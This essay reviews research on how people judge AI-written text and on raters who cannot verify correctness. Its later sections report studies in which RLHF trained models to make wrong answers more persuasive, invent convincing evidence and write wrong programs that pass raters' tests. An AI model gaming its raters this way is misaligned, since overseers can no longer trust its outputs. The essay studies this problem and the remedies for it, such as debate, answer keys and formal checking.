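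The em dash has become much more common in medical preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (Czuma, 2026) counted em dashes in the Discussion sections of 69,632 preprints. About 4% of these sections contained one in each year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 8.0% in 2024, 20.3% in 2025 and 20.9% in the first four months of 2026. Em dash use in the same papers' acknowledgments hardly changed, so a change in how the preprint website converts files can't explain the rise.

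Czuma (2026), in *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, found a similar rise in em dash use in press releases from members of the US Congress. The share of releases with an unspaced em dash in the prose rose from about 13% in 2021–2023 to 24.8% in 2025. Offices that published in every year also used more of them, though staff may have changed after the 2024 election. Czuma calls this result exploratory because the data failed a quality check set in advance.

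These trends are of little help in judging any single text. Among the 2025 preprints, 32.1% of those that declared AI help had an em dash in the Discussion, compared with 19.9% of the rest. An em dash therefore multiplies the odds that a preprint declared AI help by only about 1.6. The ratio would probably be higher if the rest didn't include preprints whose authors used AI without declaring it.

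Another 57 preprints from 2025 included a declaration that no AI was used, and 24.6% of them contained an em dash. Even for such a small sample, that is far above the 4% of earlier years. Either some of these declarations were false, or people who write without AI now use em dashes more often.

Comparisons over longer periods can also mislead because of how the papers were scanned. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a computing conference, found that the em dash disappeared in some years and came back in others, depending on the scanning. The rate was fairly steady when all the ways of typing a dash were counted together.

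### Flawless grammar

Correct grammar was a sign of human writing in 2021, when GPT-3 still made more mistakes than journalists, but it has since become a sign of AI. Polish was still somewhat useful as a sign of AI in the summer of 2025, when Xu and Malkin collected answers to an online survey. Their raters judged answers from participants who showed signs of using AI to be significantly more polished than the other answers.

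But polish can also come from a human editor, and automatic detectors score it inconsistently. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by second-language writers with versions that native speakers had edited. The same edits made the text look more like AI to some detectors and less like AI to others.

### Writers who expect a check

Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, tested whether people write differently with AI when they think their text will be checked for it. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces on remote work, with a chatbot available. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their text, and nine did not. A group of 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's piece in 54.1% of 1,999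 comparisons.

Tabach reports a p-value of 0.0002, but this overstates the evidence. The test treats every comparison as independent, even though they all involve the same 41 texts by 21 people. If a few of the warned writers happened to have a more human-seeming style, that chance difference would affect hundreds of comparisons. The texts did vary a lot, with judges choosing some about 30% of the time and others more than 70%.

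One of the warned writers never used the chatbot, and judges chose that person's two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, the overall figure falls to about 52.1%, which wouldn't differ significantly from 50% even if all 1,999 comparisons were independent. The warning may have put this person off using AI, which would be a real effect, but one case isn't enough to show that it did.

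The two groups' texts didn't differ clearly in sentence length, pronouns or any other feature Tabach measured. Most writers in both groups had pasted in the chatbot's text almost word for word. Tabach concludes that the judges noticed something the measurements didn't capture, but chance differences between so few writers would explain the result just as well.

AI text can be harder to detect when it imitates a particular author's style. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which three commercial detectors caught nearly all ordinary AI text but missed about 13% of the imitations. People can also be deliberately deceived, as Jakesch and colleagues showed with profiles selected to seem human.

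### How often a flag is right

When a judge flags a text as AI, the chance that the judge is right depends partly on how many of the texts came from AI in the first place:

odds after a flag = odds before it × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 texts are AI-written. The experienced judges in Russell and colleagues' study recognised 92.7% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. A judge with those rates would flag about 46 AI texts and 31 human ones, so about 60% of the flagged texts would be AI-written.

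The inexperienced judges flagged 56.7% of AI texts and 52.5% of human texts. Given 50 AI texts and 950 human ones, a judge with those rates would flag about 28 of the AI texts and 499 of the human ones. About 5% of the flagged texts would be AI-written, roughly the same share as if the judge had picked texts at random.

| Share of texts from AI | Experienced judge's flags that are right | Inexperienced judge's flags that are right |
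|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 1% |
| 5% | 60% | 5% |
| 20% | 88% | 21% |
| 50% | 97% | 52% |

Most experiments resemble the bottom row. A teacher whose students rarely use AI is closer to the top row, and even a very good judge in that position would accuse many innocent students.

The 60% figure is also uncertain because the 3.3% false positive rate comes from only five mistakes in 150 verdicts. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 7.6%. If 5% of texts were from AI, an experienced judge who flagged a text as AI would then be right between 39% and 77% of the time.

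### Suspected survey answers

Xu and Malkin's study shows the same problem in practice. They recruited 250 people through Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, two sites where people take surveys for pay, and asked them about drones. Two researchers rated how likely AI was to have written each person's answers. In the main conditions, which allowed copying and pasting, they suspected that AI had written 17.9% of the responses.

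The raters' agreement was 0.718 out of a possible 1, far higher than among Jakesch and colleagues' judges. But raters can agree and still be wrong, and nobody knew for certain which participants had used AI. The best available evidence came from the survey page, which recorded copying and pasting, and from a final question asking participants whether they had used AI. Of the people the raters suspected, 80% had either pasted text in a suspicious pattern or admitted to using AI.

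By those signs, 5 of 150 participants on Prolific had used AI, compared with 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The raters suspected six people who had shown neither sign, most of them on Prolific. So on Prolific, at least four suspicions were apparently wrong and at most five were right. On Mechanical Turk, at most two were apparently wrong and at least 30 were right. The same two raters applied the same standards on both sites, but their suspicions were much less likely to be right on Prolific, where few participants used AI.

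### Accusations in book reviews

Outside experiments, people can accuse an author of using AI without being asked to judge. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) studied 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored how strongly each review suggested that AI had written the book, and 38 reviews (4.4%) passed the threshold, though two of these didn't mention AI authorship.

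Suspicion was most common for books about generative AI, at 13 of 37 reviews, though all 13 concerned just three titles. Gardening came next with 5.7%, and American history was lowest with 0.8%. The main reasons in the 36 genuine accusations were:

| Main reason | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Writing style, such as em dashes | 8 |
| None given | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
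| Visible AI output, such as odd images | 4 |
| An author who seems not to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's other books | 1 |

Some of this evidence is good. Readers can check whether an author exists, and sometimes several reviewers of the same book independently pointed to such problems. Style and shallowness are much weaker evidence, because people wrote shallow books long before chatbots.

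Nobody established who wrote most of these books, so the study can't show how many accusations were false. Two were certainly false, since one reviewer in 2024 called most of a 2018 book AI-generated, and another in 2025 thought a 2019 book read like ChatGPT, which didn't exist until 2022. Dibia suggests that "AI-generated" is turning into a general complaint about formulaic writing. If so, some reviewers may not mean it as a claim about authorship, though a shopper could easily take it as one.

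### Which writers attract suspicion

Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, tested whether readers' suspicion of the same writing depends on who seems to have written it. About 940 Americans read press releases that supposedly came from freelancers, whose names and photographs the researchers varied. People had written all the releases, but the researchers had changed half of them to sound like AI, using more words and rarer ones.

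| Comparison | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|
| Men and women | 42.2% and 35.3% |
| White and Black men | 40.2% and 37.2% |
| East Asian and white men | 42.0% and 35.1% |

The difference between men and women was significant, and it appeared mainly in the wordier releases. The racial difference in the second row was not significant. The East Asian freelancers' disadvantage was significant in a simple analysis but not in one that included writing style. With only two names per group, none of these results is very secure.

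Participants who were sure a person had written the release rated their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at about 75 out of 100, compared with about 40 for those who were sure AI had written it. Some in the second group may have suspected AI because they already disliked the writing.

Kadoma and colleagues changed the apparent writer but kept the prose the same, so they tested stereotypes about second-language writers rather than reactions to their writing. Evidence about the writing itself comes mostly from tests of detection software. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts an experiment in which early detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written more than half of a set of essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, but almost no essays by American eighth-graders. Enriching the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays with ChatGPT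 reduced false flags, and simplifying the eighth-graders' vocabulary increased them.

Those detectors evidently flagged text with plain vocabulary as AI. Inexperienced human judges may not have this bias, because they tend to suspect long and unusual words instead. Not all detectors have it either. When Park and colleagues ran 13 detectors on academic writing by second-language authors, the false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

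Autistic people have also reported being falsely accused of using AI, among them a professor whose emails seemed artificial to a reader. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, found that a detector from 2019 flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums on Reddit as AI-generated and 1.5% of those from general forums. The difference is small, the detector is obsolete, and the result doesn't show how human readers react.

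Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Kadoma and colleagues found no such racial difference, but their participants read press releases by people they didn't know, while a teacher may know the student. The survey also relies on the teenagers' own accounts.

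### A dispute over a novel

In March 2026, the publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* and stopped selling it in Britain, after many people on social media claimed that AI had written most of it. The detection company Pangram estimated that AI wrote about 78% of the text. Ballard denies writing with AI, says that an editor used it on the earlier self-published version, and is pursuing legal action. The Chinese news site ifeng relayed this account from the magazine WIRED in *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026).

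Even if Pangram's figure is exactly right, it can't settle the disagreement, because it describes only the text, and the two sides disagree about who put it there.

Several companies now sell software that records a writer's typing and revisions as proof of human work. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, points out that someone could retype a chatbot's text while the software is running. Honest writers may have gaps in their records if they switch between documents or dictate notes on a phone.

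## What this implies for raters who cannot verify what they judge

Whether a text is correct is a separate question from who wrote it, since people and chatbots both write true and false sentences. When developers pay raters to score AI answers, they usually want to know whether the answers are correct. They use the scores to compare models and to train new ones.

Raters often can't check what they are scoring. Someone with three minutes to assess an answer about a long report can't read the report, and most people can't check a proof in advanced mathematics. Such raters are a bit like people judging whether AI wrote a text, because both can see the text but not the fact they have to judge.

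### The argument from detection to oversight

The experiments on authorship suggest a worry about such raters, which goes like this:

1. A rater who can't observe whether an answer is correct has to infer it from visible features, such as how confident, detailed or fluent the answer is.
2. Some of those features may be poor signs of correctness, or raters may read them backwards, as Jakesch and colleagues' judges did with grammar mistakes.
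3. Developers train models to give answers that raters approve of.
4. The training strengthens whatever wins approval, and that may be the features and not the correctness.

An invented example shows how step 4 could work. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and half sound assertive, with no connection between the two. Raters approve them at these rates:

| | Assertive | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|
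| Correct answer | 80% | 60% |
| Wrong answer | 60% | 40% |

These raters can partly distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, approving 70% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones, or 60% overall. Overall approval would rise to 70% if the model got everything right and still sounded assertive half the time, or if it always sounded assertive and got no more answers right than before. Sounding assertive is much easier to learn. A developer who sees only the ratings can't tell which change occurred, but if the model only became more assertive, raters would approve 60% of its wrong answers, up from 50%.

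So the argument holds only if raters reward features that don't correlate with correctness and training makes models produce more of those features. Experiments on authorship can't establish either condition.

### Features that make wrong answers look right

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides good direct evidence that raters reward the wrong features. The researchers had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and told them to sound cautious and unsure in some cases and authoritative in others. Crowdworkers who didn't see these instructions marked the errors, and the researchers marked a sample more carefully themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers.

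The cautious answers had fewer factual errors than ordinary ones by the researchers' count, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers thought they had more. That is a cue used backwards, just as in the experiments on authorship. Crowdworkers also neglected a valid cue, since answers in complex language contained fewer factual errors but the crowdworkers' error counts hardly changed with complexity. (The researchers knew what they were testing for, so their own marks aren't a perfect standard.)

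Other crowdworkers gave each answer a single score for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered this score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Training a model on these scores would therefore reward it much more for not refusing than for getting its facts right. More assertive answers also tended to get higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but good answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that tone raised the scores.

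Length has a similar effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

When people read the models' usual explanations, they were more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence, which the researchers took from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, was higher for the correct answer 75–78% of the time. Under the formula for pairs, d′ is 0.3–0.4 for people and about 1 for the models. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about their mistakes that didn't reach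 the reader.

The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to do better. On multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Ignorance can't explain the results of a smaller study. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals from fields such as finance and healthcare 15 critical-thinking questions, each with an answer from GPT-5. The researchers had changed the final conclusion of seven answers and left the reasoning before it intact. A participant could catch these errors by noticing that the conclusion didn't follow. These are the estimated acceptance rates:

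| Length of answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 76% |
| Medium | 81% | 46% |
| Long | 80% | 69% |

Participants accepted short wrong answers about as often as short correct ones. I wouldn't read much into the advantage of medium-length answers, though, because spreading seven wrong answers over three lengths leaves only two or three questions for each.

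 The comparison between correct and wrong answers is sturdier, because it draws on all 15.

How well people catch errors also depends on the kind of error. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people checking step-by-step reasoning had the most trouble spotting missing steps. They also reported more trust in the model when they had overlooked an error, though the trust may have been a cause or a result of overlooking it.

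People also don't seem to know which presentation helps them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), participants compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning. Their most popular choice for catching errors was a layout that splits a problem into easier subproblems, but with it they saw errors in 20.8% of the correct solutions, compared with 7.7% for plain step-by-step reasoning.

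Academic training doesn't ensure that raters catch errors either. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had three researchers evaluate answers from four chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators tended to reward long answers with many references, even when the references were outdated, irrelevant or nonexistent. The questions in the last round were about things that didn't exist. When asked what had changed in an invented UNESCO charter, Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators objected. The study had only three evaluators, all from one institution, so it illustrates how attentive readers can miss such errors but can't show how often they do.

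### When training rewards approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of step 4. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect ratings, train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and then adjust the language model until the reward model scores its answers highly.

Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one based on ratings of similar answers and one on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot had shown that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Human raters then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, without knowing whether the model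 had produced it before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the model was correct, but it made the arguments for wrong answers more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test a rater wrote, and they were harder to read. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't putting in less effort.

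But in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report a serious problem in the experiment's code. The reward models were never given the stories, so they couldn't tell which answers were correct. The language model received only the beginning of each story, which in about 86–88% of cases wasn't enough to answer the question. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, which left it to learn to be persuasive instead.

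Fluri, Chandna and Carroll reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check long documents either.

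The critics are right that ordinary training wouldn't normally hide the material a question is about, so the experiment is weak evidence about what ordinary training does. But they didn't repeat the part with human raters, and they reran only one of the three versions. The original ratings still show that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people.

The disagreement also suggests that the danger depends on how much of the story the judge can read. When the reward model could see the story, the model being trained learned to earn reward by answering correctly. When the reward model couldn't see it, higher reward no longer meant more correct answers. A human rater with three minutes and a story of about 5,000 tokens is somewhere in between, because most people would need around a quarter of an hour just to read it.

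Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, provide some separate evidence, though mostly with AI models as raters. They followed two small models through the stages of their training. In one, training on people's preferences made wrong answers to school maths problems harder to catch. Of the wrong answers that the AI raters had accepted without an explanation, they rejected 72% when the explanation came from the model as it was before this training, and 60% when it came from the model afterwards.

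Zhu and colleagues also found that wrong answers from more accurate models were harder to catch. This may be because these models get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes are on harder questions, where anyone would struggle to find them. The models don't necessarily argue more persuasively.

### Where the comparison with authorship fails

People who are bad at telling AI text from human text can still be good at finding errors. Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates whether answers to competition-style maths problems were correct. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, presumably because they could work on the problem themselves. When they also saw the model's explanation, they judged correctly 80.9% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

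No calculation on a paragraph can show who wrote it, but a rater can check other work by redoing a sum, opening a cited report or running a program. Step 1 of the argument fails whenever the rater has the time and skill to make these checks.

Expertise also plays a different role in judging whether an answer is correct than in telling whether AI wrote it. Linguists did badly at spotting AI abstracts because knowing about language isn't the same as knowing how chatbots write. But a cardiologist can use medical knowledge to judge whether the dose in an answer is dangerous, even if they can't tell that a chatbot wrote it.

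Access to tools doesn't guarantee a proper check, though. Wen and colleagues' raters could run the programs and write as many tests as they had time for, but still approved nearly half of the wrong programs after training.

Raters also usually know that an AI wrote what they are reading, which may affect how critically they read it. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. Everyone saw comments from the same collection, but with different labels. On a five-point scale, the fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when labeled as human-written and 2.53 when labeled as AI-written. The sound comments got similar ratings under every label.

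People who saw no label rated the fallacious comments 2.40, which suggests that the human label made people less careful, rather than that the AI label made them more careful. Raters who know they are reading AI output should mostly escape this effect. But ordinary readers who mistake an AI text for a human one may be more forgiving of its reasoning.

### Five raters and a shared mistake

Developers can ask several raters about each answer and go with the majority. If each rater is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five is right with probability

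10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time, a useful gain. But some answers may have a feature that tends to mislead everyone, such as a confident tone around a false claim. If each rater is right only 40% of the time on those answers, the majority is right 31.7% of the time, which is worse than a single rater.

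Now suppose a quarter of the answers are misleading in this way:

| Raters per answer | Ordinary answers | Misleading answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 59.1% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 67.3% |

Each added rater improves the panel's overall accuracy, so a developer would see a panel that was getting better, even though it misjudges the misleading answers more and more often. Overall accuracy can't rise above 75%, however many raters the developer hires.

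Training on approval could make this worse by making misleading answers more common. If half of all answers were misleading, a panel of any odd size would have an overall accuracy of 50%. If more than half were, each additional pair of raters would lower the panel's accuracy.

Raters can correct each other only if they make different mistakes. The five experienced judges who together were right about 299 of 300 articles paid attention to different things, which presumably helped them do this. Five raters who are all swayed by a confident tone can't correct the mistakes it causes.

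### Items with known answers

An obvious remedy is to mix in items whose answers the developer already knows and tell raters when they get one wrong. The best evidence that this might work comes from judgments of authorship, where feedback made Milička and colleagues' Czech readers less likely to attribute the more readable text to a person. It is unclear whether feedback would also make people who rate correctness less trusting of assertive answers.

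The items with known answers would have to contain the misleading features. Hosking and colleagues included some easy checks, in which one of two answers belonged to a different prompt. Raters scored that answer lower more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly paying attention, but they still overlooked factual errors.

Known items can also correct the ratings without changing the raters. Let r be the share of correct answers that raters approve and w the share of wrong answers that they approve, both measured on the known items. Then

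share of answers that are correct = (approval rate − w) / (r − w)

In the invented example with assertive answers, r was 0.70, w was 0.50 and the approval rate was 60%. The formula gives 50%, which is correct. After the model learned always to sound assertive, approval rose to 70%. With the old values of r and w, the formula now gives 100% correct answers, but the true figure is still 50%. Measuring again on the trained model's own answers gives r = 0.80 and w = 0.60, and with these values the formula gives 50% again. The correction therefore works only if the developer keeps making new known items from the latest model.

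The answer key can also be wrong, especially on hard questions, where the experts who write it may make mistakes. Raters who get feedback based on a faulty key would learn to reject correct answers.

### Debate and outside checks

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the rater decides between them. Researchers hope each side will expose the other's mistakes, including ones the rater would have missed. They often compare debate with advice from a single AI that argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

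In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate. When a single adviser disagreed with their initial view, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. A more capable adviser can do more harm. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes work by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time, so raters became less accurate as they agreed more often with stronger advisers.

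*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

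This is encouraging but less impressive than the 16-point gain sounds. The debate group started well below 50%, so it had more room to improve, and it ended only moderately above chance. The two groups finished about nine points apart.

Carro and colleagues also tried panels. Weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human raters. Discussion was riskier, because in panels of similar members, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true in diverse panels. These results somewhat support choosing varied raters and collecting their votes before they talk to each other.

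Debate has done less well elsewhere. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier experiments suggests that debate helps when the debaters can see a source text that the rater can't, but doesn't consistently beat answering directly when they have no such advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the AI, but every method succeeded less often as the AI got stronger.

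An AI can also help by criticising an answer instead of arguing for one. Zhu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each factual claim in smaller models' explanations and flag the doubtful ones in the text. This raised AI raters' scores on a balanced measure of accuracy by about 3 to 9 percentage points. Rewriting the explanations in a clearer or more professional style didn't help consistently. The raters needed new information, which came from a checker that had more knowledge than the model it was checking, and there may be no such checker for answers from the strongest models.

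An easier remedy is to match a model's wording to its internal confidence, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Steyvers and colleagues found that it made people better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues tried something similar and found almost no improvement, apparently because their small models' confidence poorly predicted their mistakes. They also used AI models as raters, and people might have responded differently.

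### Formal checking

In mathematics, raters do not have to judge whether a proof sounds convincing if it is written for a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. In December 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking a difficult proof he had written with Dustin Clausen, because he still had small doubts about it. Volunteers led by Johan Commelin completed a Lean version in July 2022, in a project called the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

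A person still has to check that the formal statement means what the researchers say it means. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, but the person must understand the subject.

Lean's check is also much stronger than the tests Wen and colleagues' raters wrote, because a proof that a program meets its specification covers every input. A test shows only that the program works on one input, so a wrong program can pass a handful of tests.

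Most of what raters judge can't be stated formally and proved. A summary may be accurate but leave out the main point, and medical advice may be true in general but wrong for the patient. Software can still check some details, such as whether a quotation appears in its source or a total adds up, which leaves raters more time for the parts that need judgment.
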